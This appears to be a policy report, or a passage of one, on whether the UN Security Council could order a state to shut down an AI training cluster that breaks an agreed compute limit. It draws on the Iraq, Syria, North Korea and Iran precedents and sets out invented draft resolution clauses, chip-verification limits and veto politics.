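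Chilcot was not asked to rule on whether the war was legal, as Solicitors Journal noted. But a Dutch inquiry found in 2010 that the war had no basis in international law, according to *A Grand and Disastrous Deceit* in the London Review of Books. Elizabeth Wilmshurst, the Foreign Office's deputy legal adviser, resigned over the decision to go to war, according to Bindman's *Tony Blair and the Iraq war*. Goldsmith himself had acknowledged that few academic lawyers accepted the revival argument.

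This history would make it harder to agree on a mandate against State A. Two sponsors of the ambiguous resolution 1441 used it to justify an invasion that other governments that had voted for it opposed. China, France and Russia would have good reason to reject phrases such as "material breach" and "serious consequences" unless the text also made clear who decides what follows. In its 2006 demand to Iran, the Council stated that any additional measures would require "further decisions".

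Without such a safeguard, a state might still try to use the argument against State A, but it would need an earlier authorisation to revive. An order to surrender chips that did not authorise force would be a much weaker basis for the argument than resolution 678 was for the United States and Britain.

### What the invaders found

The evidence for the war turned out to be wrong. The Iraq Inquiry found that British intelligence had never examined the possibility that Iraq had no chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Analysts took Iraq's denials as proof of deception and blamed concealment when inspectors found nothing. Ministers also relied on estimates of what Iraq might still have, extrapolated from gaps in UNSCOM's records, although officials had warned that precise figures were "inherently difficult" to reach.

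The UN inspectors were more cautious. On 14 February 2003 UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, told the Council that his teams had found no weapons of mass destruction and that the items still unaccounted for might not exist. Six days later, he told Blair that it would be "paradoxical and absurd" if 250,000 troops invaded Iraq and found very little.

After searching for more than a year, the Iraq Survey Group concluded in its 2004 final report that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. It found only a small number of old chemical munitions and no evidence of a current biological weapons programme. It also concluded that Saddam Hussein had wanted to be able to restart his programmes once sanctions ended, and had kept others unsure whether he had weapons, partly to deter Iran.

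A government may therefore obstruct inspectors even when it has little left to hide. In State A's case, much of the evidence would probably come from rival intelligence agencies and from the chip designer's home state, which might have commercial or military reasons to want the data centre closed. If inspectors found only 90,000 of the 100,000 chips, the other 10,000 might be in a secret data centre, or they might have been resold, scrapped or miscounted. The Council would need someone other than the accusing states to investigate the gap before treating it as a breach.

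## How far does the Iraq precedent carry over to AI compute?

In 1991 the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its weapons programmes, so the Council has the power to require a state to disarm. But Iraq had invaded a neighbour, lost a war and accepted the Council's terms. State A has done nothing comparable, and its chips, unlike nerve gas, have civilian uses. The Council's later handling of Syria, North Korea and Iran helps to show how much Iraq's defeat mattered.

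### Iraq's conduct and State A's

The UN Security Council listed Iraq's wrongs in the preamble to resolution 687. They included the occupation of Kuwait, past use of chemical weapons, missile attacks, hostage-taking and reported attempts to obtain material for a nuclear bomb. State A has at most broken a limit on AI training that it had promised to respect, and nobody has been hurt.

Treaties already restricted much of what Iraq had to give up, but no treaty banned ballistic missiles, and other states in the region had them. The Council said it had to act against Iraq's missiles because Iraq had used them in "unprovoked attacks". It can therefore take a lawful kind of equipment away from one state, as it would with AI chips. But Iraq had already fired its missiles at other countries when the Council acted, so the parallel would be much closer if one of State A's earlier systems had already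 caused serious damage abroad.

Iraq's consent is also hard to reproduce, because State A would not be under sanctions or have just lost a war. Other governments could threaten State A or offer it something in return. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes both as ways to bring reluctant states into a draft agreement that would halt work on AI substantially smarter than humans. Those states would be offered security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and would face economic sanctions if that failed.

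### Civilian use and foreign owners

Resolution 687 let Iraq keep missiles with a range of up to 150 kilometres, and inspectors could work out a missile's range from its design. They could not check a limit on AI training from the design of the chips, because the limit applies to how the chips are used, and the same chips can run a hospital's software one day and train a forbidden system the next.

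Scher and colleagues' draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and let people keep using existing AI systems. Inspectors would therefore have to tell whether a group of chips was training a new model or running an existing one. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access to the chips until engineers have developed tamper-resistant monitoring built into the hardware.

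This is much more like UNSCOM's monitoring of Iraq's civilian industry than its destruction of chemical weapons. Destroying all 100,000 of State A's chips would also be harder to justify, since some may be doing harmless work. Marauhn's argument that the measures against Iraq had to be proportionate would apply more strongly here.

Most of what UNSCOM destroyed belonged to the Iraqi state, but State A's chips might belong to a foreign cloud company. They would also be expensive. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip older than Blackwell, at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, 100,000 chips would cost more than $3 billion.

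Resolution 687 offers foreign owners only limited help. The Council told states to enforce the arms ban regardless of existing contracts or licences, and barred Iraq and anyone in Iraq from suing over contracts that the sanctions had disrupted. Those terms protected foreign suppliers from Iraqi claims, but they would not compensate a foreign company for chips that inspectors had crushed. But foreign ownership might make destruction unnecessary, because the company's home government could order it to shut the chips down without State A's agreement, as long as State A's police had not taken over the building.

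### Counting and hiding chips

Scher and colleagues think governments could locate a state's AI chips using supply-chain records, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. UNSCOM had a similar advantage with Iraq's imported missiles because the supplier gave it delivery records.

But small gaps would matter. After six years, UNSCOM had accounted for 817 of the 819 missiles. If inspectors did equally well with 100,000 chips, they would fail to account for about 244. At the speed assumed for State A's cluster, roughly 10^15 operations per second per chip, those 244 could perform 10^24 FLOP in about seven weeks, but 10^25 FLOP would take well over a year. Scher and colleagues would not let anyone keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s would need at least two years to perform 10^24 FLOP.

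Hidden chips could also become more dangerous with time, whereas much of Iraq's nerve agent was impure and would have decayed in storage. Scher and colleagues report that better algorithms and data are rapidly improving the models that can be trained with a given amount of computing. A stock of chips too small to worry about when the Council acted might be dangerous a few years later.

### Models that outlast the chips

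Destroying the chips would not destroy a model that State A had already trained. A model is stored as weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Scher and colleagues say that modern systems have hundreds of billions to trillions of them. A trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. State A could send a copy abroad before the inspectors arrived.

Running a model also takes much less hardware than training it. Sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, enough to hold a trillion weights. State A could therefore run a very large model on a cluster small enough to escape monitoring under Scher and colleagues' draft. It could serve far fewer users or tasks at once than with 100,000 chips, and it could not train a comparable successor in any reasonable time. Removing the chips would therefore reduce the danger, but by a smaller share than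 burning mustard agent did at Muthanna, which eliminated nearly all of it.

Iraq's scientists kept their knowledge too, but to use it they would have had to rebuild factories and import equipment, which inspectors had some chance of noticing. A copied model would work as soon as someone loaded it onto suitable chips.

### Syria

On 21 August 2013 a chemical attack on a suburb of Damascus killed more than 1,000 people, according to American intelligence. The United States and its allies threatened air strikes. Russia, Syria's main ally, then negotiated a plan with the United States for Syria to give up its chemical weapons. On 14 September Syria joined the treaty banning them, and on 27 September the Council unanimously adopted resolution 2118.

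The legal basis in Syria's case differed from Iraq's. According to the UN (2013) record, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told the Council that it had not acted under Chapter VII and that the text did not allow coercive measures. The American secretary of state, John Kerry, replied that Syria now had binding obligations and could not choose whether to accept inspectors. The text supports Kerry on that point, because in *S/RES/2118 (2013)* the Council "decides" that Syria shall cooperate fully with the inspectors, which is the wording of a binding order. The Council also agreed to impose Chapter VII measures if Syria did not comply, but it never imposed any.

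Syria declared 1,328 tonnes of chemical agent to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention (OPCW, *Disposal of effluents from neutralised Syrian chemical weapons completed*, 2015). *Lessons Learned from the OPCW Mission in Syria* (Trapp, 2015) describes how the OPCW got the chemicals out of a country at war. Syrian forces moved them to the port of Latakia in 20 shipments between 7 January and 23 June 2014, with long pauses because of the fighting, and Danish and Norwegian ships took them away. An American ship, the Cape Ray, neutralised almost 600 tonnes of the most dangerous chemicals at sea between 9 July and 18 August.

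The New Arab's *Syria's chemical weapon stash '100 percent destroyed'* reported that the plan had been to eliminate Syria's whole chemical arsenal by 30 June 2014. Gas cylinders in dangerous condition delayed the work, and a company in Texas disposed of the last declared chemicals only at the turn of 2016 (OPCW's *Destruction of declared Syrian chemical weapons completed*, 2016). Trapp, whom the OPCW hired to review its work, called the mission a success.

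That judgement holds only for the weapons Syria declared. Bashar al-Assad's government had kept others and tried to mislead the inspectors, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* (2026). In August 2026, almost two years after Assad fell, the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, which its head said had been part of an undeclared stock (Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026).

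Russia's support also had limits. In August 2015 it joined the United States in backing a team to identify who was carrying out chemical attacks in Syria. The team placed some of the blame on the Syrian government, and Russia rejected its findings, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*. Russia vetoed a renewal of the team's mandate on 24 October 2017 and another on 16 November. The next day it vetoed a 30-day extension that twelve members had voted for, and the team had to stop. Russia's ambassador said that the team's work had fundamental flaws that the Council had to correct before extending the mandate, the UN (2017) reported.

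The Council can order destruction in a country that has not lost a war, as it did in Syria. But Syria had agreed to it under threat of attack, chemical weapons had just killed many people, and Syria's most powerful ally had helped write the plan. State A might accept a similar arrangement if a friendly permanent member negotiated it, but that member might then end the inspectors' work if they reported something unwelcome.

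### North Korea

North Korea is a closer parallel in one respect, because it tried to leave the agreement that restricted it. In January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, just after expelling the IAEA's inspectors. The agency referred the matter to the Council on 12 February. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, the Council expressed "concern" on 9 April. It took no further action on the withdrawal for more than three years. If State A renounced a treaty limit before starting its run, it could hope for a similarly slow response.

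The Council moved quickly only after North Korea announced a nuclear test on 9 October 2006. Five days later it unanimously adopted *Resolution 1718 (2006)*, which required North Korea to abandon its nuclear weapons and programmes completely and verifiably, and demanded that it retract its withdrawal from the treaty. The order was similar in scope to the one given to Iraq. But China and Russia would not have supported force, as RSIS (2006), a Singapore research institute, noted at the time, so the Council imposed only sanctions. It did not create an inspectorate like UNSCOM, and North Korea would not have admitted one.

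North Korea's ambassador called the resolution "gangster-like" and accused the Council of ignoring the nuclear threat from the United States (UN, 2006). The sanctions had gaps from the start. China voted for the resolution but disapproved of inspecting North Korean cargo, and Argentina said it did not intend to legislate controls on dual-use material. A chip embargo on State A would depend on the same kind of cooperation, and almost everything it covered would be dual-use.

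North Korea still has nuclear weapons, and in October 2026 its foreign ministry said sanctions would not affect its position as a nuclear weapons state (The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'*, 2026).

The Council also lost the panel of experts that investigated violations of the North Korea sanctions, which it had renewed unanimously for 14 years. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the next renewal, with thirteen members in favour and China abstaining. Russia called the panel biased and the sanctions out of date. According to the UN, the United States replied that the panel had begun to report Russia's own violations, and South Korea compared the veto to destroying a security camera to avoid being caught. The sanctions remained in force (Associated Press, 2024).

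Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, now run a replacement outside the UN, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). Its report *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (September 2026) relies on information from those governments and on public sources. The team told 35 countries in advance what it would publish and included some of their replies. Even so, China and Russia can dismiss its findings as the work of North Korea's opponents, and State A could do the same if its rivals set up a similar team to look for its chips.

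### Iran

Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz became public in August 2002. The Council demanded in July 2006 that Iran suspend enrichment, then imposed four rounds of sanctions between December 2006 and June 2010. It did not authorise force or order anyone to destroy Iran's centrifuges. It lifted the sanctions under a 2015 nuclear agreement, but they returned in September 2025 through snapback, an automatic procedure that Russia and China say was invalid. Newsroom America reported in October 2026 that vetoes had since ended the panel of experts on Iran as well, although Britain insists that the sanctions still bind every state.

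Other states attacked Iran's nuclear programme without a Security Council mandate. Stuxnet, which analysts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Natanz while the Council was still relying on sanctions. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. On 26 February 2026 American and Iranian negotiators agreed to continue talks. Two days later the United States and Israel launched a much larger attack, which killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

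The Council did not authorise the February attack, and the United States did not ask it to, according to the Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*. Its author, the lawyer Davit Khachatryan, is a strong critic of American policy and considers the attack plainly illegal. He notes that Britain, France and Germany called on Iran to negotiate without saying whether the strikes were lawful, and that Australia's prime minister supported the strikes. The Council's unanimous condemnation of the Osirak raid was much harsher than these responses.

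Khachatryan objects that accepting such strikes would let any powerful state attack a neighbour over a capability it might one day develop. State A's training run fits that description well. A government with the aircraft to destroy State A's data centre might conclude from Iran's case that it could act alone with tolerable diplomatic consequences, and so never ask for a mandate. State A might conclude from the same case that negotiating would not protect it and that it should disperse its chips or put them underground.

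### How long the Council takes

| Case | What prompted action | Time until the Council's main order | Time from the order to destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Invasion of Kuwait, August 1990 | 8 months | Just over 3 years for declared chemical weapons, just over 5 for Al Hakam |
| Syria | Chemical attack, August 2013 | 37 days | 9 months to remove the declared weapons, over 2 years to destroy them all |
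| North Korea | Withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, January 2003 | 3 years 9 months | No destruction under the resolution |
| Iran | Exposure of Natanz, August 2002 | Nearly 4 years | No destruction under a mandate |

A training run can be far shorter. State A's cluster, at 10^20 operations per second, would pass Scher and colleagues' limit of 10^24 FLOP in less than three hours. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was close to the frontier in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train by their figures, or 11 hours on this cluster. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take nearly four months. Real projects take longer than these times because developers run trials first, restart after faults and keep refining the model afterwards.

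The Council's fastest response in these cases came five days after North Korea's nuclear test, but the Council had already passed a resolution on the country's missiles that July and, three days before the test, had warned it not to go ahead. State A could perform more than 4 × 10^25 FLOP in five days, and about 3 × 10^26 in the 37 days the Council took to respond in the Syrian case. The Council would therefore probably be too late to stop a run of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, but it might interrupt one of 10^27 if it learned of the run at the start.

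It could do that without destroying the chips. In July 2007, when North Korea was cooperating, IAEA inspectors took five days to confirm that five of its nuclear facilities had shut down and to apply seals. Inspectors could probably seal a data centre about as quickly if State A let them in and turned off the power. But State A could reverse the step quickly. North Korea had begun cutting the agency's earlier seals on 22 December 2002, and it ordered the inspectors out five days later.

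The Council would have more time if it acted before the run began. Building a data centre for 100,000 chips takes many months, and its power supply is hard to hide. But State A would not yet have broken the limit and could say that the centre was for civilian use, as Iraq said of Osirak.

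## What would a mandate to disable AI compute have to say?

A resolution on State A would have to specify how serious a breach must be, who decides that it has happened, and what other states may then do. The Council left these questions open over Iraq. The draft clauses below are invented examples. They assume that State A has accepted a limit of 10^25 FLOP on any training run and that its 100,000 chips are in one known data centre.

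### The finding and the ban

> 1. The Council determines that State A's refusal to stop the training run at the named data centre, in breach of a limit it accepted, is a threat to international peace and security, and acts under Chapter VII.

The finding is narrow so that governments can vote for it without declaring AI in general a threat. The main fear about the climate draft was that it would make a similarly broad declaration about climate change. The finding would bind every UN member, but Graham notes that such a finding does not by itself authorise force.

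> 2. State A shall not carry out or permit any training run above 10^25 FLOP. The count includes later training of the same model and the training of any model used to teach it.
>
> 3. State A shall not run, copy or transfer the model that the present run produces.

The compute limit would be contentious. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposals whose outright bans start at points between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. The rule for counting compute matters almost as much. Ansari describes how a developer could train a large "teacher" model above a limit, never release it, and use it to produce a smaller model that stays below. The resolution would also need an annex on how to count operations at different levels of precision, because chips do more operations per second at lower precision. Scher and colleagues count operations both as they are and converted to a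 standard 16-bit format, then use the higher total.

A fixed threshold would go out of date, and changing it would need another Council vote. Scher and colleagues' draft lets the head of a technical body change a threshold immediately for thirty days in an emergency. The Council could give its chief inspector a similar power within a set range.

Clause 3 is included because the model will still exist after the chips are disabled. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that once catastrophically dangerous systems exist, governments have to monitor when models are run as well as when they are trained, even on small clusters.

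### Declaration and inspection

> 4. State A shall declare the location, type, number, serial numbers and owners of its AI chips, within 24 hours for the named data centre and within 15 days for any other group of more than 16 H100s or their equivalent.
>
> 5. Inspectors employed by the UN may enter the named data centre at any time, and any other site within 24 hours of asking. They shall not copy the model, its code or its training data.
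>
> 6. A gap in State A's records is not in itself a breach. The inspectors shall investigate it and hear State A's explanation before they report.

Clause 4 puts the duty to disclose on State A, as resolution 687 did with Iraq. Scher and colleagues would give states 120 days to register their chips, which is reasonable for a treaty but far too slow for this mandate.

Clause 5 responds to the spying that discredited UNSCOM. The temptation to spy would be greater in an AI inspection, because an inspector could copy the model, which the Council considers dangerous and a rival government would value. Clause 6 is meant to prevent a repeat of 2003, when governments treated missing paperwork as evidence of hidden weapons.

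### From pause to destruction

> 7. The following steps apply in order.
>
> (a) State A shall cut power to the training cluster within six hours and let inspectors seal it within 24.
>
> (b) If the inspectors report that State A has not done so, the chip designer's home state shall make the company withhold updates, spare parts and any licences the chips need.
>
> (c) If the cluster is still running after seven days, or State A restarts it, State A shall hand over the chips for storage abroad. The owners keep title to the chips, but nobody may use them.
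>
> (d) The inspectors shall destroy the stored chips only if State A tries to retake them or breaks the limit again. State A shall not destroy any chips itself.

The first deadline is short because the cluster could finish a run at the limit in little more than a day. Step (b) would have little immediate effect, because today's chips have no known remote lock and a cluster can run for some time without updates or spare parts.

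Storage comes before destruction because it is reversible and spares foreign owners an undeserved loss. The ban on using stored chips stops State A's rivals from profiting. The last sentence of step (d) guards against secret destruction like Iraq's in 1991. Scher and colleagues similarly want a certificate for every chip destroyed, and would count a broken chip as working until its destruction is certified.

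### Who may use force

> 8. If the inspectors report that the cluster is still running after 14 days, the states named in the annex may use all necessary measures to disable it. This permission covers only the named data centre and ends after 90 days. No earlier resolution authorises force against State A.

Clause 8 is meant to prevent states from claiming implied authorisation. Graham says the Council must authorise force expressly and usually states a specific purpose. He cites as an exception resolution 678, which the United States and Britain later used as the legal basis for attacking Iraq. Clause 8 names a building, a list of states and an end date, so none of those states could easily use it to justify a wider war.

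China and Russia might still insist on a second vote before anyone used force, as the Council promised in its 2006 demand to Iran. A second vote would be the better safeguard against abuse, but State A's cluster would keep running while the Council debated, and a permanent member could veto the second resolution after allowing the first.

### Exemptions, reports and the return of the chips

> 9. State A may keep up to 1,000 chips running for hospitals, emergency services and utilities. The inspectors shall limit the connections between these chips and review the exemption every 30 days.

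Sanctions on Iraq caused widespread hardship among civilians, and State A would publicise any hospital that lost its computer systems, which is a reason to exempt essential civilian services. But State A could use the exempt chips for forbidden training. A thousand of its chips would need about 116 days to perform 10^25 FLOP, so monthly reviews would give inspectors three chances to catch a forbidden run. Slow connections would also hinder training, because with the methods of 2025 it needs much more bandwidth than running a finished model. This protection is weakening, however. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

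> 10. The inspectors shall report to the Council every week and publish the evidence for any finding against State A, with State A's reply attached.
>
> 11. The embargo shall end and State A shall get its chips back 30 days after the chief inspector reports that State A has made a full declaration, installed monitoring equipment and obeyed the ban for six months.
>
> 12. All remaining measures shall end after two years unless the Council renews them.

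Under clause 10, the inspectors decide whether there has been a breach, whereas in 2003 Tony Blair made that judgement himself. Clause 11 gives State A a reason to cooperate, because State A knows exactly what it must do and does not depend on its rivals' goodwill.

### The reverse veto

Without clauses 11 and 12, the measures would continue until the Council voted to lift them, and any permanent member could veto that vote. The American lawyer David Caron called this the "reverse veto" in 1993. MERIP (1995) described how it worked in the sanctions on Iraq, where ambiguous resolutions let members disagree about what Iraq still had to do, so each permanent member could block any change. In State A's case, the chip designer's home state could keep a competitor's data centre closed long after the danger had passed.

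An end date removes this problem, but State A could then wait for the measures to run out, or rely on a friendly permanent member to veto their renewal, as Russia did with the investigators in Syria and the panel on North Korea. In the draft, the force clause therefore expires after 90 days and everything else after two years.

Clause 11 uses a different device, which *Ending Security Council Resolutions* (Galbraith 2015) calls a trigger termination. The Council specifies who else can end a measure, what standard they must apply and how soon the change takes effect. In 1995 it decided that certain sanctions would end a fixed time after the Secretary-General reported that Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia had signed the Dayton peace accords. In 2015 it made the end of its sanctions on Iran depend on a report from the IAEA.

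Galbraith argues that such clauses are lawful if they protect against arbitrary use, and that they make a hesitant permanent member more willing to let a resolution pass. Opinio Juris' *The Security Council Resolution on the Iran Deal* (2015) reports that when Caron earlier proposed that resolutions set a special voting procedure for their own termination, a lawyer at one permanent member's UN mission gave him a "quick and dismissive" reaction.

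The mandate could also include a trigger for restoring measures that had been lifted. The 2015 resolution let any single participant in the Iran agreement start the return of sanctions. In September 2025, China and Russia tried to extend Iran's sanctions relief by six months, but the Council rejected their proposal, Global Issues reported. The sponsors could add a similar clause to restore measures if State A broke the limit after recovering its chips.

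### What inspectors could not yet prove

Inspectors can count chips, seal them and check that the power is off, but they would struggle to prove that a particular training run had taken place if State A denied it.

The most direct method would be proof of training. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals, with a record of the data used, and inspectors rerun parts of the training to see whether the results match. Ansari rates this as still needing research and development. It also works only if the developer has kept honest records from the start, which State A would have no reason to do.

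Another method is to monitor the data centre's connections. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a system in which a verifier records a timestamped fingerprint of all traffic entering and leaving, and the operator must later show that the work it declared accounts for that traffic. This could expose undeclared work, but only if the recording equipment was in place before the run began. It would therefore be more useful for the monitoring in clause 11 than for proving the original breach.

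The exemption in clause 9 is hard to police with existing methods. Nvidia's H100 has counters that record its operations, but Ansari considers them the weakest option against a hostile owner because they were built for debugging and are accessible through the chip's firmware. High electricity use shows that a cluster is busy, but the cluster could be running a climate simulation rather than training AI. Software that classifies workloads has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centres, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who is trying to disguise the work.

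The nationwide declaration in clause 4 is another weak point, because outsiders could not fully check it. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that outsiders can find most undisguised sites with at least 10,000 H100s or their equivalent, mainly by satellite. One classifier they cite found every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts but missed all the smaller ones. If a government is actively hiding its chips, they say, outsiders cannot rule out even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. As for clause 3, a state can always keep another copy of a model, and inspectors have no test to show that it has not.

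For these reasons, the coercive steps in the draft depend on whether the cluster is switched off rather than how many FLOP it has performed. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as reliable even when other monitoring leaves doubts, because an operator can cut power to the whole facility from a single point. The Council would still need evidence of the training run for its finding in clause 1. Unless State A had announced the run, that evidence would probably come from intelligence agencies or whistleblowers.

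### Legal limits on the Council

Most lawyers accept that the Council must act within the Charter's purposes and principles, but they disagree about who can enforce this. Graham believes not even the International Court of Justice could overrule the Council on the facts, such as whether State A's run is a threat. He leaves open whether the court could examine a resolution's legal validity, which it has never done.

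Lawyers also broadly agree that the Council must obey peremptory norms, which are fundamental rules such as the ban on genocide. Disabling computers would not normally come close to breaching them.

Proportionality is much more contested. Marauhn thought the measures against Iraq had to be proportionate, and Article 42 permits such action "as may be necessary". But Graham finds no indication in the Council's practice that the necessity and proportionality tests for self-defence limit the Council's powers. The draft would probably be acceptable on either view, because it begins with a reversible pause and allows destruction only after repeated defiance.

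The law of armed conflict would apply to any state that bombed the data centre. It allows attacks only on military objectives, meaning objects that make an effective contribution to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage. A commercial data centre training a civilian model might not qualify, however dangerous the model was. Scher and colleagues mention that an agreement could treat AI data centres as military facilities because of the threat they might pose, but a treaty label might not satisfy this test. They also note that data centres are often near cities, which increases the risk to civilians.

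The Council would find it very hard to defend waiving these rules, because in 2022 the UN's International Law Commission listed the basic rules of humanitarian law among the peremptory norms. The sponsors would do better to state in clause 8 that the law of armed conflict applies.

Human rights law is less settled. In *Al-Jedda*, the European Court of Human Rights presumed that the Council does not intend states to violate human rights unless it says so clearly. According to Peters in *Power, Procedures and Periphery*, the legal scholar Devika Hovell goes further and sees the Council as a trustee for the international community, with duties to consult, give reasons and account for its actions. Graham, by contrast, says the Council does not have to give reasons.

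### The Kadi judgments

Courts have had more influence over how governments carry out the Council's decisions. In October 2001 a Council committee listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of al-Qaeda, and the European Union froze his assets. Kadi sued, and in 2005 the EU's lower court held that if an EU measure merely carried out a Chapter VII resolution that left the EU no choice, the court could review the measure's substance only for compliance with peremptory norms. EU Monitor's *Judgment of the EU General Court in Case T-85/09 KADI II* summarises the 2005 ruling.

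The European Court of Justice disagreed in 2008. It held that EU courts must review such measures against fundamental rights, although they cannot review the resolution itself. The EU had not told Kadi the evidence against him, so the court annulled the freeze as it applied to him. The European Commission then obtained a summary of reasons from the UN committee and froze his assets again.

Kadi won again in July 2013. According to *Commission v. Kadi*, a case note on the judgment, the court found most of the reasons detailed enough for him to answer, but nobody had produced evidence to support them. The Commission had only ever had the UN's summary. European Sanctions' *The ECJ's judgment in Kadi II* (2013) suggests that by examining the facts so closely, the court may have moved towards reviewing the basis of the UN's own decision, even though it annulled only the European measure.

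A company from State A could use these judgments if an EU government froze its chips or closed its cloud accounts under the mandate. The EU would have to defend the measure with evidence, and secret intelligence that the designer's home state refused to share would not be enough. This is another reason for clause 10 to require the inspectors to publish their evidence. But the judgments do not bind courts outside the EU, so they would help little against a lock ordered by the US government.

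They would also probably come too late. Kadi's litigation lasted more than eleven years, and the UN took him off its list before the final judgment. AI chips are typically in use for only a few years, so a company that won a case that long would recover obsolete hardware.

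## In which cases would a veto block the mandate?

Any permanent member could defeat a resolution on State A by voting against it, however carefully it was worded. Whether any member would do so depends on where the chips are, who owns them and which governments are friendly with the host. This report has so far assumed that State A has no permanent seat and no named protector, but few of the world's AI chips are in a country like that.

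### Where the chips are and who owns them

The research group Epoch AI uses customs records and production data to estimate how many AI chips end up in each country. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share is still growing and reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Chinese-language news report on the same data. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but relies more on weaker chips.

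*The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), cites an older estimate that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025. The dataset behind that estimate covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, but the customs records are consistent with it.

The United States and China together have about 82% of the total, which leaves at most 18% for all other countries, including the other three with vetoes, France, Britain and Russia. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined have less computing power than one site that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major AI data centre known to be operating. The United Arab Emirates is more promising as a host. They rank it with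 the United States as the most competitive place to build, mainly because large projects there get finished fastest.

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. That figure nearly matches the share located in the United States, but only by coincidence, since it includes chips the companies own abroad and leaves out other American owners such as SpaceX.

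G42, an Emirati company, is to build a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, in the UAE, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate part of it. A Council order for the UAE to close the campus would also shut down the American companies' operations there, and the United States could veto it. But the US government could also tell those companies to stop a training run without going to the Council. China could have a similar interest in some foreign sites, because its companies rent computing power abroad.

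### How the permanent members have used the veto

From the UN's founding to the end of 2025, the permanent members cast 320 vetoes on 264 drafts and amendments, according to Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026). The Soviet Union and Russia cast 155 of them, the United States 94, Britain 30, China 21 and France 18. Vetoes have become more frequent, with 36 in the 25 years from 1990 to 2014 and 47 in the next ten years.

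The five permanent members use the veto differently. The United States most often uses it to protect Israel, and in September 2025 it blocked another demand for a ceasefire in Gaza, according to UN News' *Security Council* (2025). Russia vetoed a draft resolution on its invasion of Ukraine the day after the invasion began. China cast 15 vetoes between 2007 and 2025, all alongside Russia, but it often abstained when Russia was ready to veto alone. France and Britain last used the veto in December 1989, when they joined the United States in vetoing a condemnation of the US invasion of Panama.

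Commercial interests have also led to vetoes. Between 1974 and 1981, the United States, Britain and France jointly vetoed ten draft resolutions on South Africa and its occupation of Namibia. All three had strong economic ties with South Africa and argued that punitive measures would be counterproductive.

The Strait of Hormuz, a shipping route between Iran and Oman, is the most useful recent case for judging a mandate on State A. Iran attacked commercial ships there after the American and Israeli attack on Iran in February 2026. Security Council Report's *Middle East Crisis* (2026) describes Bahrain's response, a draft resolution under Chapter VII that would have let states use "all necessary means" to keep the strait open, with no end date. China and Russia objected that this could legitimise force without clear limits. PBS reported that France also opposed authorising force.

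Bahrain kept weakening the text. It dropped the reference to Chapter VII, limited the area to the strait and nearby waters, set a time limit of at least six months and restricted states to "defensive" means. Finally, it removed the authorisation. The draft that reached a vote on 7 April only encouraged states to coordinate defensive measures such as escorting ships, though it still found that Iran's actions threatened international peace. Eleven members voted for it, but China and Russia vetoed it.

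This suggests that careful drafting might not save a mandate on State A. The invented clause on force relies on some of the same devices, a named place and an end date. China and Russia also complained that the text ignored the American and Israeli attacks that had started the crisis, which no such device could address. They could make the same complaint if State A's training run followed a similar attack or a long campaign of American export controls.

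The United States and Bahrain offered a new draft resolution on Iran in May, again without Chapter VII, but diplomats still expected vetoes, according to Al-Monitor (2026). On 17 September eleven members supported renewing the panel that monitored sanctions on Iran, but China and Russia vetoed the renewal, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). China's deputy ambassador blamed the impasse on America's withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear agreement and its strikes on Iran during negotiations, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

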